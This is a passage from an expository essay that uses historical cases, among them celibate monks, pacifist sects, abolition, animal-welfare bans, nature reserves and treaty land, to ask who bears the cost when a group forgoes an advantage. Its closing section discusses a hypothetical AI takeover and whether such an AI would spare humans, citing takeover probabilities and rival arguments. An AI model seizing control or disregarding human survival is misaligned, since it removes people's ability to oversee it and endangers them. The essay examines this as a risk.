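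von Pein, Harper and Zietsch (2023), in *No evidence that religious celibacy confers inclusive fitness benefits*, objected that a gain to the brother is not enough. If one of two sons becomes a monk and the other has 1.75 times the usual number of children, the family still has fewer grandchildren than it would from two ordinary sons. They also suspected that the comparison of fathers was unfair, because it included men with only one son, who would rarely send him away. They could not check, because the researchers had withheld much of the data to protect the families' privacy.

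In their reply, *Studying human culture with small datasets and evolutionary models*, Micheletti, Ge and colleagues (2023) pointed out that younger brothers usually have fewer children anyway. In their sample, first-born men with a brother averaged 1.08 children and younger brothers averaged 0.45, a total of 1.53. A new analysis found that a first-born man whose only brother was a monk had 1.59 times as many children as one whose only brother was not. On these averages he would have about 1.72 children, slightly more than two ordinary brothers together. But the younger brothers had had less time to start families. If they eventually had as many children as their elder brothers, parents with two ordinary sons would have more grandchildren than parents with one son a monk.

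Among fathers with at least two sons, those with a son who was a monk had about 14% more grandchildren, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 14% fewer to 51% more. The estimate is too uncertain to show either a gain or a loss. Micheletti and colleagues take it as a sign that monks' families don't end up with fewer grandchildren, which is consistent with the data but not established by them. Government limits on family size since the 1980s make the practice's earlier effects even harder to determine.

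Other evidence supports the idea that families use celibacy to avoid dividing their wealth. Šaffa, Sherbaji and Mace (2026), in *Religious celibacy is linked to marriage and wealth transmission practices*, compared 352 societies and found lifelong religious celibacy mainly in monogamous societies where children inherit wealth, especially land. Monks tended to be more common where the groom's family pays at marriage, and nuns where the bride's family pays, though some of these links were weak. In a related population of Tibetan herders, *Having a monk in the family and all-cause mortality* found that older people with a monk in the household were less likely to die over seven years. Healthier or luckier families may have found it easier to spare a son, which could partly explain this result.

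Tibetan monasteries and Shaker villages both required celibacy, but they recruited differently. Tibetan monks had married brothers who shared their religion and raised sons who might become monks. Married couples who became Shakers stopped having children, so the faith lost potential members. The government closed the monasteries in the Tibetan area in 1958, but enough laypeople kept the religion that parents began sending sons again soon after the monasteries reopened about twenty years later.

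### If the host society disappeared

The Shakers would last no longer than their youngest member without outsiders to convert. Tibetan monks could continue as long as laypeople of their own faith supported them and had sons, so they depend less on people with different values. The outcome for the Haredim would depend on what they were willing to change about their way of life. Berman noted that Haredi men in New York and London generally leave full-time study earlier than those in Israel, and their communities also have large families. The faith can evidently survive without decades of study, though an Israeli community that lost its subsidies would also have to provide its own soldiers.

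The kibbutzim had farms, factories and members who fought, so they had more trouble maintaining equal pay than defending themselves. The surrounding society threatened equal pay because the most productive members could leave for better opportunities in nearby cities. But it also rescued the kibbutzim when banks and taxpayers absorbed part of their debts.

The Amish could feed themselves better than most people if the shops closed. But they also use modern hospitals and sell to outsiders, and their refusal to fight would leave them defenseless against anyone who wanted their land. The Hutterites also refuse military service. In 1918, during the First World War, two Hutterite men died after American military prisons mistreated them for refusing to serve. Most of the colonies then moved to Canada, where they could keep their pacifism because the country was willing to take them.

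Pacifist communities could not all rely on such a refuge if they became the majority. At their average growth rate since 2017, the Amish would match the present population of the United States in about 215 years. They are very unlikely to keep growing that fast, because land would become scarce and habits would change. Long before they reached that size, however, they would have to hire outsiders to guard the border, persuade their neighbours to disarm, or give up their refusal to fight.

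## Historical cases of leisure, abolition, animal welfare and the arts

The Amish can refuse to fight because their neighbours defend the country. A whole society that gives up an advantage usually has no larger society to protect it, so its own members, its customers or its rivals have to bear the loss. The cases of foragers' leisure, Britain's campaign against the slave trade, its ban on sow stalls, and live music show who bore the loss and for how long.

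### Leisure and the first farmers

Assadi gives the rise of agriculture as an example of a change that almost nobody would have chosen. It probably also meant longer hours. In *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, the economist Samuel Bowles (2011) used records of recent foragers and of farmers with hand tools to estimate how much food an hour of work produced. He included the time spent husking and grinding, and growing the grain that farmers lose in storage or keep for seed. Farmers averaged 1,041 kilocalories an hour and foragers 1,662. At those rates, a family needing 10,000 kilocalories a day must work 9.6 hours if it farms and six if it forages.

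These figures are rough because Bowles had data on few foraging groups and their returns varied widely. The difference narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance in one of his two tests. But most of the known biases favour farming. Recent farmers have metal tools and crops improved by thousands of years of selection, while recent foragers live mostly on land that farmers didn't want.

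The Agta of the Philippines, some of whom now farm, provide a more direct comparison. In 2019, Mark Dyble and colleagues reported that those who mainly farmed worked about 30 hours a week and those who mainly foraged about 20. Women in the camps most involved in farming had about half as much leisure as women in camps that only foraged. However, according to *Relatedness within and between Agta residential groups*, Agta foragers trade away about 28% of their food by weight, usually for rice, and get roughly three times as many calories in return. Some of their leisure therefore depends on having farmers nearby.

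The spread of farming is puzzling if it was such hard work. Bowles points out that a forager could gain by planting a small plot instead of chasing the scarcest game. That explains why people farmed a little, but not why they gave up foraging almost entirely. He suggests that settled mothers could raise more children, so farming groups grew. Their stored grain and livestock also attracted raiders, so they had reason to arm themselves and could then push their neighbours off the land.

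Property may have mattered too, since few people will sow a field if anyone may harvest it. WGBH's *Why Humans Took Up Farming* (2013) describes a later study in which Bowles linked farming to ownership. The Christian Science Monitor's *How did humans go from foraging to farming?* reports on another paper that emphasises property rights and small groups more than productivity.

Foraging gave way to farming slowly. Bowles notes that the domestication of rice in China may have taken up to five thousand years, and *Spread of the cycles* cites cases of people returning from farming to foraging. Where farming did take over, farmers worked longer hours than foragers, and the foragers they displaced lost land.

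### Bread and flowers

Later inventions could have restored some of that leisure. The usual explanation of why they didn't comes from Thomas Malthus, who argued that any increase in income would lead to more births and fewer deaths until people were poor again. Wu (2015), in *If Not Malthusian, Then Why?*, argues that this explanation is incomplete because some goods improve people's lives without increasing their numbers. He calls these goods luxuries, uses flowers as his example, and compares them with bread. A good is more of a luxury the higher this ratio is:

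extra well-being from one more unit ÷ extra population growth from one more unit

Suppose an island produces 1,000 loaves and 200 flowers a week, however many people live there, and its population is stable when each person eats ten loaves a week. It then supports 100 people with two flowers each. If a better way of growing flowers doubles the number of flowers, the population stays at 100 and everyone is permanently better off, with four flowers each. If a better oven doubles the bread instead, the population eventually rises to 200 and everyone is worse off than before, with the same ten loaves but only one flower each.

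Leisure is a luxury in this sense, except where rest helps people survive or raise children. If methods of producing luxuries had improved slightly faster than methods of producing food, living standards would have kept rising, even with Malthus's mechanism at work. Wu attributes the long stagnation to competition between groups. People tend to move from places with plenty of food and few luxuries to places where life is better, and they bring their methods of producing food with them. Conquerors also spread these methods. His simulations suggest that even a slight bias toward the spread of food-producing methods can cancel a strong tendency for living standards to grow.

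This is a model, and the stagnation it explains may have been less complete than Wu assumes. He cites estimates that income per head doubled in England between 1270 and 1700 and almost tripled in the Netherlands between 1000 and 1500. If these estimates are right, some societies kept their luxuries for centuries.

### Shorter hours since 1870

Industrial countries have since regained much of the lost leisure. Michael Huberman and Chris Minns estimate that a full-time worker in Germany put in about 3,280 hours a year in 1870. By the late 2010s, the average German worker put in under 1,400. British hours fell by about 40%. Output per hour meanwhile rose more than tenfold, so workers could take part of the gain as free time and still produce far more than their great-grandparents.

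The economist John Pencavel analysed records of British munitions workers from the First World War and found that output at 70 hours a week differed little from output at 56. An employer could therefore have given workers those 14 hours off and lost almost no output. Cuts below about 50 hours did reduce output, roughly in proportion.

Whether shorter hours make exports more expensive depends on pay. If people work 10% less and earn 10% less, the labour in each product costs the same. But France kept most workers' monthly pay unchanged when it cut the standard week from 39 hours to 35 around 2000, which by itself raised the cost of an hour's labour by about 11%. The government offset part of this increase by cutting payroll taxes, which moved that part to taxpayers, and many workers accepted slower pay rises. Cyprien Batut, Andrea Garnero and Alessandro Tondini later studied five European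 reforms, including the French one, and found little effect on employment. That is some evidence against serious damage to competitiveness, but the study covers only a few years.

Over longer periods, a country that works less still has a smaller economy than it could have. Germans now work about a quarter fewer hours a year than Americans. If output per hour were equal, Germany would have about a quarter less output per worker to spend on anything, including weapons. No war has tested how this would affect Germany, partly because it belongs to an alliance whose strongest member works longer hours.

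Governments have also tried to stop rivals from gaining an advantage by working longer hours. The first convention of the International Labour Organization, in 1919, limited work in industry to eight hours a day and 48 a week. Like the agreement among the Sunday shopkeepers, it bound only those who agreed to it, and neither Britain nor the United States ratified it.

### The price of ending the slave trade

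Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807, then spent sixty years trying to end other countries' slave trades. British ships had carried 52% of the enslaved people transported across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), the political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape call the campaign the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimate its average annual cost from 1808 to 1867 as follows:

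| Source of loss | Share of national income |
|---|---|
| Patrols, diplomacy and courts | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| The slave trade and supplies for it | 0.55% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Lost business in shipping sugar | 0.23% |
| Dearer sugar for British consumers | 0.24% |
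| Published total | 1.78% |

The rows add up to 1.95%. The difference equals the row for exports to West Africa, which the slave trade row may already include. By either figure, the campaign took a larger share of income than foreign aid did in Norway, the most generous donor between 1975 and 1996, which gave 1% a year.

The historian Alan Lester objects that campaigners for a naval memorial use this estimate to present nearly 2% of national income as the cost of the patrols, which was only 0.05%. Most of the rest is money that Britain would have made from slavery. A country that gives up a crime can still fall behind rivals who go on committing it, so forgone profits belong in a measure of competitive disadvantage, even though giving them up isn't generosity. If ships, sailors and capital found other work, the disadvantage was smaller than the lost trade.

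Sugar producers lost the most. Sugar output in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter in the 35 years after 1807, while output in competing slave economies more than tripled. By 1850, Britain's share of world sugar production had fallen to 15%. About 5,000 Britons also died, mostly of disease.

The people Britain claimed to be helping bore losses too. When Parliament ended slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it awarded the owners £20 million and the enslaved people nothing, and made many of them keep working for their former owners until 1838. Lester also disputes that the navy simply freed the captives it found on slave ships, since the 1807 Act allowed officials to enlist them or bind them as apprentices for up to 14 years.

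### Why Britain kept paying

The most committed abolitionists were Dissenters, Protestants who did not belong to the Church of England. Many feared that God would punish the nation for slavery. They also saw the planters as part of the corrupt establishment that denied Dissenters equal rights at home. Kaufmann and Pape conclude that hardly anyone makes such large sacrifices purely out of concern for foreigners, and that people are more likely to make them as part of a campaign to reform their own society.

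Dissenters never came close to a majority, but after the electoral reform of 1832 they made up about 21% of voters. In the elections from 1835 to 1857, only 4 to 16 percentage points separated the two main parties, so either could lose power by offending Dissenters. Politicians accepted the expense because refusing was riskier. Kaufmann and Pape call this a "saintly logroll". In ordinary logrolling, politicians trade votes on one another's favourite issues, but the abolitionists offered no reliable votes on anything else.

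Lester takes this as support for the view that British antislavery was mainly self-interest. It explains why politicians gave way, but not why so many voters insisted on a policy that made their sugar more expensive. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that the researchers Gwee and Tan analysed parliamentary votes on ending the patrols and found that principled opposition to the slave trade was the main reason for supporting the patrols.

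That principle had limits. Until 1846, higher duties on foreign sugar protected colonies without slaves, and this cost British consumers more than £5 million a year. Parliament then voted to equalise the duties, dropping the part of its antislavery policy that shoppers noticed. Slave-grown sugar became easier to sell in Britain, planters in Brazil and Cuba wanted more slaves, and the trade from West Africa grew to more than 78,000 people a year. By then Britain was spending more on a part of the policy that shoppers didn't notice, its naval patrol off West Africa, which had grown from fewer than ten ships before 1835 to about 30.

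Britain's naval supremacy let it force its ban on the slave trade on other countries, but only on weak ones. Slavers could avoid British patrols by flying the flag of a country that had not agreed to searches. In 1839, Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships anyway, and in 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, after which Brazil enforced its own ban. Britain backed down when the United States objected to searches in 1841 and 1858. Kaufmann and Pape credit British efforts with about 80% of the trade's elimination. The historian David Eltis, whom Lester cites, thinks the patrols achieved little and that the trade ended because Brazil and Cuba withdrew from it.

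Both views fit a campaign in which threatening governments worked better than chasing ships. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* concludes that liberals should use force sparingly and look for alternatives.

Britain could afford all this because its strength no longer depended on sugar. Paul Bairoch estimates that its share of world manufacturing rose from about 4% in 1800 to about 20% in 1860. Even at the campaign's peak in the mid-1840s, the patrols used only about 15% of the navy's warships in commission, according to Eltis. After Cuba banned slave imports in 1867, no large Atlantic rival still gained from the trade, and most of Britain's remaining disadvantage disappeared. A poorer country, or one whose main industry was sugar, might have given up before then.

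### Sow stalls and imported pork

A sow stall is a metal crate too narrow for a pregnant sow to turn around in. Britain banned stalls from January 1999, after giving farmers eight years' notice. European single-market rules prevented it from excluding pork from countries that still used them, so British farmers had to compete with producers not bound by the ban.

The United Kingdom's breeding herd then shrank from about 800,000 sows in the late 1990s to fewer than 500,000 ten years later. Home production fell from roughly four fifths of the pork people ate to about half, and imports made up the difference. The pig industry claimed that about two thirds of the imported meat came from farms that would have been illegal in Britain. To that extent, the ban moved sows' confinement abroad instead of ending it.

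But the ban was only one of several problems. The pound rose from an average of about 2.35 German marks in 1996 to about 2.9 in 1998, so pork at the same price in marks became about a fifth cheaper in Britain before the ban took effect. Pig prices also collapsed across Europe in 1998 and 1999. A wasting disease then spread through British herds, swine fever broke out in 2000, and foot-and-mouth disease closed export markets in 2001.

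Keeping sows in groups probably hurt farmers much less than the exchange rate did. Researchers at Iowa State University found that sows housed in groups in simple hoop-shaped barns produced piglets 11% more cheaply than sows in stalls. But converting to group housing still required money when farmers were losing it, and some probably left the business instead. Nobody has cleanly separated these causes, but the timing suggests that the ban made the decline worse and did not start it.

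The rest of the European Union restricted stalls in 2013, though it still allowed them for the first four weeks of pregnancy. This removed most of the difference between British farmers and their main competitors, but the British herd did not return to its old size, because fairer rules alone don't bring back farmers who have sold their land and dismissed their workers.

A ban on sales avoids some of this damage. Suppose a kilo of pork costs £1.00 to produce with stalls and £1.05 without them. If a country bans only the stalls, its farmers must sell at £1.05 while imports sell at £1.00. If it bans the sale of all pork produced with stalls, foreign farmers must also spend £1.05 a kilo to supply that country, and shoppers pay the extra 5p. Local farmers remain at a disadvantage only when they export.

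California's voters approved a law of this kind, Proposition 12, in 2018. It bans the sale of most fresh pork from the offspring of sows kept in less than 24 square feet each, wherever the farm is. California produces almost none of its own pork but eats about 13% of the national total, which makes it too large a market for many producers to ignore. Economists at the US Department of Agriculture later estimated that the law raised the price of the cuts it covers in California by about 20% on average. That is much more than the likely difference in farm costs, perhaps because suppliers had to keep compliant pork separate and it was scarce at first.

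Pork producers argued that California's law unconstitutionally regulated farms in other states. The Supreme Court upheld the law in May 2023, by five votes to four, and refused in June 2025 to hear another challenge. But the federal government sued California over its egg rules in July 2025, and a bill introduced in Congress that month, the Save Our Bacon Act, would stop states from imposing such standards on livestock raised elsewhere. Congress can still override the law despite the court's ruling, so California can protect sows in Iowa only while Congress allows it.

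### The string quartet's rising price

The economists William Baumol and William Bowen argued in *Performing Arts: The Economic Dilemma* (1966) that live performance grows steadily more expensive compared with manufactured goods, even if performers waste nothing. A half-hour quartet will still take four players half an hour to perform a century from now. Economists call this effect *cost disease*.

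Suppose a carpenter makes one £10 chair an hour, and carpenters and musicians both earn £10 an hour. A concert takes four musicians ten hours each, including rehearsals, so it costs £400, the price of 40 chairs. If carpenters' output per hour rises by 2% a year and their pay rises with it, both double in about 35 years. Chairs still cost £10, but musicians now need £20 an hour or some will become carpenters.

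| Years elapsed | Hourly pay | Price of a chair | Cost of a concert | Working hours needed to pay for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £10 | £10 | £400 | 40 |
| 35 | £20 | £10 | £800 | 40 |
| 105 | £80 | £10 | £3,200 | 40 |

After 105 years, the concert costs as much as 320 chairs, but paying for it still takes 40 hours of work, or 24 minutes for each person in an audience of 100. A rich society can therefore keep its quartets without spending a larger share of its income on them, and if the money comes out of consumption, it need not fall behind rivals that buy chairs instead. However, audiences may notice the price and buy something else.

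Baumol and Bowen found, as they expected, that the New York Philharmonic's cost per concert had risen by about 2.5% a year since 1843, compared with about 1% for wholesale prices. The economist Tyler Cowen has disputed their pessimism, arguing that new forms, better instruments and wider distribution do make the arts more productive.

Ticket sales rarely cover an orchestra's costs. In the United States, donors have in some years given more than concerts earned, and taxpayers help indirectly because donations are tax-deductible. German governments pay most of their orchestras' costs directly, yet the number of publicly funded orchestras fell from 168 in 1992 to about 130 in 2018, mainly through closures and mergers in the former East Germany. Musicians also subsidise music when they accept lower pay than they could earn in other work.

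Recording removes most of the cost for listeners who don't need to be in the room. If 100,000 people buy a recording of the £400 concert, the musicians' labour costs each buyer less than half a penny. But cheap copies can also replace the players. After films got soundtracks in the late 1920s, American cinemas dismissed roughly 20,000 musicians within a few years, so fewer people could make a living by playing music even though more could hear it than ever before.

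### Removed, spread or afforded

Cutting very long working hours and recording music come closest to removing the competitive disadvantage, because employers lost little output and listeners could still hear the quartet. Britain eventually removed the disadvantage of abolishing its slave trade, but only after decades of losses and by coercing weaker states. Because Britain had to protect abolition by force, this case doesn't prove that abolition paid for itself.

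European pig rules and Proposition 12 mostly spread the cost of animal welfare among competitors and shoppers, so that one country's farmers don't bear it alone. Subsidies similarly spread the cost of orchestras among taxpayers, but they don't make the society as a whole better able to compete with a rival that has no orchestras.

Most modern leisure, live music and most of Britain's campaign against the slave trade have depended on a surplus. Rising productivity or an industrial lead left enough to spare, and no rival was close enough to exploit the difference. The foragers' leisure probably lasted for similar reasons until farmers wanted their land.

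## The record of reserves and enclaves

A few peoples still live by foraging on land that loggers, miners or farmers would take if a government let them. A reserve is the simplest kind of enforced protection. Wild animals, isolated tribes and monks have all relied on someone stronger to uphold their boundaries.

### Protected land and similar land

By August 2026, protected areas covered 17.36% of the world's land and inland waters, and other conservation sites brought the total to 18.45%, according to Protected Planet's *Discover the world’s protected and conserved areas*. The total for the sea was 10.03%. In April, IUCN, the international conservation union, reported a total of 1.66% for the high seas, which no state controls. The high seas make up more than 60% of the ocean's surface, so about nine tenths of the protected sea lies in national waters.

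Designating an area as protected may change nothing there, and Klimmek (2026) reports that only 6.7% of protected and conserved areas have a recorded assessment of how well they are managed.

Comparing land inside reserves with land outside can overstate the effect of protection if the reserves are on land that people were unlikely to clear anyway. Joppa and Pfaff (2010), in *Global protected area impacts*, found that about 94% of protected land had natural cover in 2000, compared with 78% of unprotected land, a difference of 16 percentage points. But suppose farmers would clear 5% of a country's mountains and 50% of its plains. If the government declared the mountains a reserve and did nothing to enforce it, the reserve would keep 95% of its natural cover and the plains 50%, a difference of 45 points that protection did not cause.

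Real reserves resemble this example. In *High and Far*, Joppa and Pfaff (2009) showed that reserves in most of the 147 countries they studied were disproportionately on high, steep land where people were unlikely to farm or build anyway. Their later study matched each sampled square kilometre of reserve with the most similar unprotected one, in features such as slope, type of ecosystem and distance from roads and cities. With this matching, the estimated gain fell from 16 points to 4. Protection made more difference on flat land near cities, where governments have created fewer reserves.

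Protection can achieve much more where the threat is close. *Potential of different area-based governance mechanisms for achieving Global Biodiversity Framework goals* (Negret, Rincon-Parra and colleagues, 2026) used similar matching in the Peruvian Amazon. Between 2005 and 2021, strict reserves avoided about 60% of the forest loss expected on similar land, less strict ones about half, and Indigenous lands about a fifth. Mining concessions lost about a quarter more forest than similar land did. Li (2024) found that reserves worldwide were 33% more effective than unprotected land at reducing habitat loss. They mostly kept out new buildings but were worse at keeping out farms.

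In Europe, protection seems to have had almost no effect on how people use land, according to Toulouse School of Economics' *Why Europe’s forests aren’t as green as they look*. Many reserves are in places that nobody was about to develop, and where there is pressure to develop, the rules are often weak enough to let farming continue. The paper also found no sign, up to 30 years after designation, that protected land fared better than similar land as pressure grew, which would be expected if governments were protecting it against later threats.

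### When governments redraw the boundary

*The uncertain future of protected lands and waters* (Golden Kroner, Qin and colleagues, 2019) counts 3,749 cases in which governments weakened, shrank or abolished protected areas, across 73 countries between 1892 and 2018. These removed protection from about 520,000 square kilometres and loosened the rules on another 1.66 million. Of the cases with a known cause, 62% involved industrial development such as mines, dams, roads and large farms. By 2020, PADDDtracker, a public database, listed more than 4,400 cases in 74 countries. Thant, Røskaft and colleagues found 73 cases in Myanmar.

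The count includes changes that did little harm. Of 269 cases in the United States, 186 came from a single 2016 rule that let Native American tribes gather plants in national parks. The count also depends on how thorough the search is. The 3,048 reserves affected worldwide are about 1% of today's total, but thorough searches found that governments had cut protection in 20% of land reserves in Australia and 43% in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Most recorded cases date from after 2000, perhaps partly because records are better and more reserves exist.

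Opponents of a reserve need to succeed only once to open it, however many times they have failed. In 2017, the US Congress approved oil and gas development in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge after 114 failed proposals over 30 years. Even if each attempt had only a 1% chance of success, there would be about a 69% chance that at least one of 115 succeeded.

Governments reversed about a quarter of the cuts worldwide and two thirds of those in the Amazon. President Trump reduced Bears Ears National Monument in Utah by 85% in 2017, and President Biden restored it in 2021. But Golden Kroner and colleagues warn that the habitat may not recover even after a boundary is restored.

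### Peoples who refuse contact

North Sentinel Island, in India's Andaman Islands, has one of the strictest boundaries around any people. The Sentinelese, who may number between 50 and 200, live by hunting, fishing and gathering, and they meet most visitors with arrows. India forbids anyone to come within five nautical miles and patrols the surrounding sea. It stopped sending expeditions with gifts in the 1990s.

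Some outsiders have still reached the island. In 2006 the Sentinelese killed two fishermen whose boat had drifted ashore, and in 2018 they killed an American missionary who had repeatedly tried to make contact, according to Latin America Bureau. Indian police arrested another American who landed in 2025. Even a friendly visitor could kill many islanders by bringing influenza or measles. Isolated peoples have little immunity to these diseases because they have lived without them, just as the island birds that could not fly away from rats had lived without rats.

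The boundary may have protected them from what happened to their neighbours, the Great Andamanese, who numbered in the thousands when Britain founded a penal colony at Port Blair in 1858. By the 1960s, disease and settlement had left about 20 of the Great Andamanese.

The campaign group Survival International counted at least 196 uncontacted groups in its survey *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025). They live in ten countries, mainly around the Amazon, according to PBS's *Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade* (2025). CBS News' *Half of uncontacted Indigenous tribes "could be wiped out" in 10 years* reports that logging threatens nearly 65% of them, mining about 40% and agribusiness about 20%, and that the survey warns half could disappear within ten years. That forecast is a campaign group's warning about what will happen if governments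 do nothing, and nobody can count hidden groups precisely.

Popular Science's *Half of all uncontacted Indigenous tribes may disappear by 2036* quotes the survey's claim that these peoples thrive when others respect their rights. The claim is hard to test without entering their land, but deforestation rates give some indirect evidence about Indigenous peoples in general. Sze (2021) cites research on Bolivia, Brazil and Colombia that found between 3% and 88% less deforestation in Indigenous territories with legal title than on similar land outside. Legal title apparently kept outsiders away very well in some places but hardly at all in others.

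### Treaty land in the United States

Native American nations had written treaties with the United States, but Congress broke many of them when settlers wanted the land. In 1868, the United States promised the Sioux a reservation that included the Black Hills in present-day South Dakota, which the Lakota hold sacred. Under the treaty, any sale of the land needed the signatures of three quarters of the adult men. An army expedition found gold in 1874, miners rushed in, and in 1877 Congress took the hills with the signatures of only about a tenth of the men.

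In 1980, the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $105 million to the Sioux for the Black Hills. The Sioux have refused the money because taking it would mean accepting the sale of the land. With interest, the fund has grown to more than $1 billion. The refusal has kept their claim alive for more than four decades, but they have not regained the hills.

Congress took much more land through the General Allotment Act of 1887, which divided reservations into family plots and opened what was left to settlers. Many supporters, including reformers who called themselves friends of the Indians, believed private farms would help Native Americans prosper. By 1934, when Congress ended the policy, Native American land had shrunk from 138 million acres to 48 million.

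Courts seldom stopped this. In 1903, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could override such treaties without the tribes' consent. But an old treaty can regain its force. In 2020, the court held that the Muscogee (Creek) reservation in Oklahoma still existed for purposes of federal criminal law, because Congress had never clearly abolished it.

### Monasteries and charitable endowments

English monks had secure legal title to their land and centuries of royal favour. In the 1530s, about 800 religious houses owned perhaps a fifth to a quarter of the country's land. But they had no soldiers, and after Henry VIII broke with Rome in 1534 they had no outside protector he feared. His officials surveyed their income in 1535, and the next year Parliament closed most houses with incomes under £200 a year. The last house surrendered in 1540. Most monks got pensions, but Henry executed several abbots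 who resisted.

The Crown soon sold much of the land to pay for wars, which made the seizure very hard to undo. When Henry's daughter Mary became queen in 1553, she restored Catholicism but had to leave most of the estates with their buyers.

The *waqf*, a form of endowment under Islamic law, was an attempt to solve this problem. An owner could turn shops or farmland into a waqf, which would fund a fixed purpose, such as a school or a fountain, forever. In *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law* (2001), the economist Timur Kuran describes an implicit bargain between founders and rulers. The founder supplied a public service and could pay himself or his relatives to manage it, while rulers hesitated to seize property that their subjects considered sacred.

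Rulers sometimes seized waqf property anyway. Sultan Mehmed II took over many endowed estates in the 1470s, largely to support his army, though his son returned many of them. In the nineteenth century, Egyptian and Ottoman rulers brought much endowed wealth under state control. Kuran argues that a waqf had little power to resist because it wasn't a self-governing corporation and could not easily combine with others to gain political influence.

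Endowments also became less useful with age. If a founder paid for an inn on a caravan route and traders later switched to ships, the inn's managers would have little freedom to spend the money elsewhere, because the rule that kept greedy heirs from diverting it applied to them too. Judges and managers found some ways around founders' instructions, but Kuran thinks the system adapted too slowly to compete with modern organisations. Once an endowment was obsolete, a ruler could more easily defend confiscating it by saying he would spend the money on something people needed.

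### Why some boundaries lasted

Protection has often lasted longest where outsiders wanted little. North Sentinel has no natural harbour, and few farmers want a steep mountainside. But unwanted land can suddenly become valuable. In the 1870s, after settlers had pushed them out of Kansas, the Osage bought rocky land in what is now Oklahoma, partly because they expected white farmers to leave it alone. Oil later made them some of the richest people in the world, and in the 1920s outsiders murdered at least two dozen of them, many for their shares of the oil income.

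Nature reserves face the same danger as demand for minerals grows. Ren, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Global mining has undermined forest conservation within and beyond protected areas*, found that about 11% of the forest lost to mining between 2001 and 2020 was inside reserves, rising to about 19% in the last five years. New reserves may account for part of the increase, since the researchers counted losses only after a reserve existed.

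A strong patron can keep outsiders away, as India does for the Sentinelese. The Amish and the Haredim also depend on states that grant them exemptions. But English kings had protected monasteries for centuries before Henry VIII took their land. Henry also gained the power to dissolve the colleges of Oxford and Cambridge in 1545, but he spared them and founded another, probably in part because they trained clergy and officials. A patron is more dependable when it gains something from the people it protects, so groups with nothing to offer are less secure.

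Legal standing gives people a claim they can press, and in Oklahoma it outlasted a century of neglect, but a court ruling does little for a weak people unless someone stronger is willing to enforce it. In 1832, the Cherokee won a Supreme Court ruling that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory. The federal government did not enforce the ruling, and in 1838 the army drove most of the Cherokee west on a journey that killed thousands.

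Rivalry among strong states can also help a reserve or enclave survive. In 1959, twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed to keep military bases out of Antarctica and set aside their disputes over who owned it. Each preferred an empty continent to one that a rival controlled. But rivals can instead agree to divide a weak neighbour. Russia, Prussia and Austria did this to Poland in three stages between 1772 and 1795, until no Polish state remained.

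These cases can't show how much each advantage contributes, because most lasting enclaves had several at once. North Sentinel has a strong patron, a legal ban on visits, little of value to outsiders, and inhabitants who defend it. Historians also know less about enclaves that disappeared early.

### Would a far stronger AI leave humans a share?

Some people hope that AI systems that took control of the world would still leave humans something like a reserve. In online discussions in 2023, Paul Christiano argued that doing so would take such a tiny part of an AI's resources that even slight concern for people would be enough. Most humans are not selfless, but many would give up a little to avoid wiping out a weaker species, and an AI might have a trace of the same attitude.

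Christiano did not think this made a takeover safe. For example, an AI might kill people while fighting for control, even if it had no use for their land afterwards. In a post that April, he put the probability of an AI takeover at 22% and the probability that most humans would die because of one at 11%. Those figures imply about a 50% chance that most people would survive a takeover if one happened.

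An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and lose very little energy, because the Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. The AI would leave the gap only if it valued human survival at more than that fraction, say a billionth, of everything else it could do with the Sun's energy.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that such an AI would kill everyone, replied in *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* that the AI wouldn't have a reason to spare Earth just because it would lose little by doing so. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and he doesn't send $77 to everyone who wants it.

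This is a good answer to anyone who relies only on how little is being asked. But Arnault does spend money on things he cares about. In 2019, his family and company pledged €200 million to rebuild Notre-Dame cathedral, a far larger fraction of his wealth. One reader of the post agreed with Yudkowsky provided that the AIs did not care about humans, which Christiano disputes.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023) that even slight concern for humans will not appear in an AI by default. He also doubts that such concern would take the form people want. An AI that liked having humans around might prefer to keep a few million simplified copies of them on a computer. Allotment is a historical example of concern taking a harmful form. The reformers who supported it cared more about Native Americans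 than most voters did and meant to help them, but the policy took 90 million acres of their land.

The record of nature reserves gives some support to each side. People have protected more than a sixth of the world's land, a share hundreds of millions of times larger than the share of the sun's light that the Earth needs, so modest concern can evidently achieve a great deal. But people benefit from nature, and a powerful AI might not benefit from humans in the same ways. People have also mostly protected land they had little use for.

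The Earth would be nearby and useful to the first such AI, because it would contain all the AI's factories and its nearest supply of metal. Leaving it alone would therefore slow the AI down most at the beginning. If the AI had no rivals, the delay would matter little in the long run, since ten years is less than a billionth of the longest journey on Sandberg's estimate of the farthest reachable distance. The delay could matter a great deal if another AI was racing for the same resources and did not wait.

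Human property might be safer if AI systems needed secure property rights among themselves and feared that robbing humans would weaken those rights. But American settlers respected one another's land titles while taking Native American land. The law treated the two groups differently, and settlers had little reason to fear that their own land would be taken next. Bostrom's doubt that slower growers could protect their property applies especially to owners who can't help enforce the law.

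Whether several AIs would be safer than one depends on what each could do alone. Suppose there are ten, and each independently has a 20% chance of caring slightly about humans. The chance that at least one cares is about 89%, and one would be enough if it could give the others resources in exchange for sparing the Earth. But if any one of the ten could destroy the Earth and would do so unless it cared, all ten would have to care, and the chance of that is about one in ten million.
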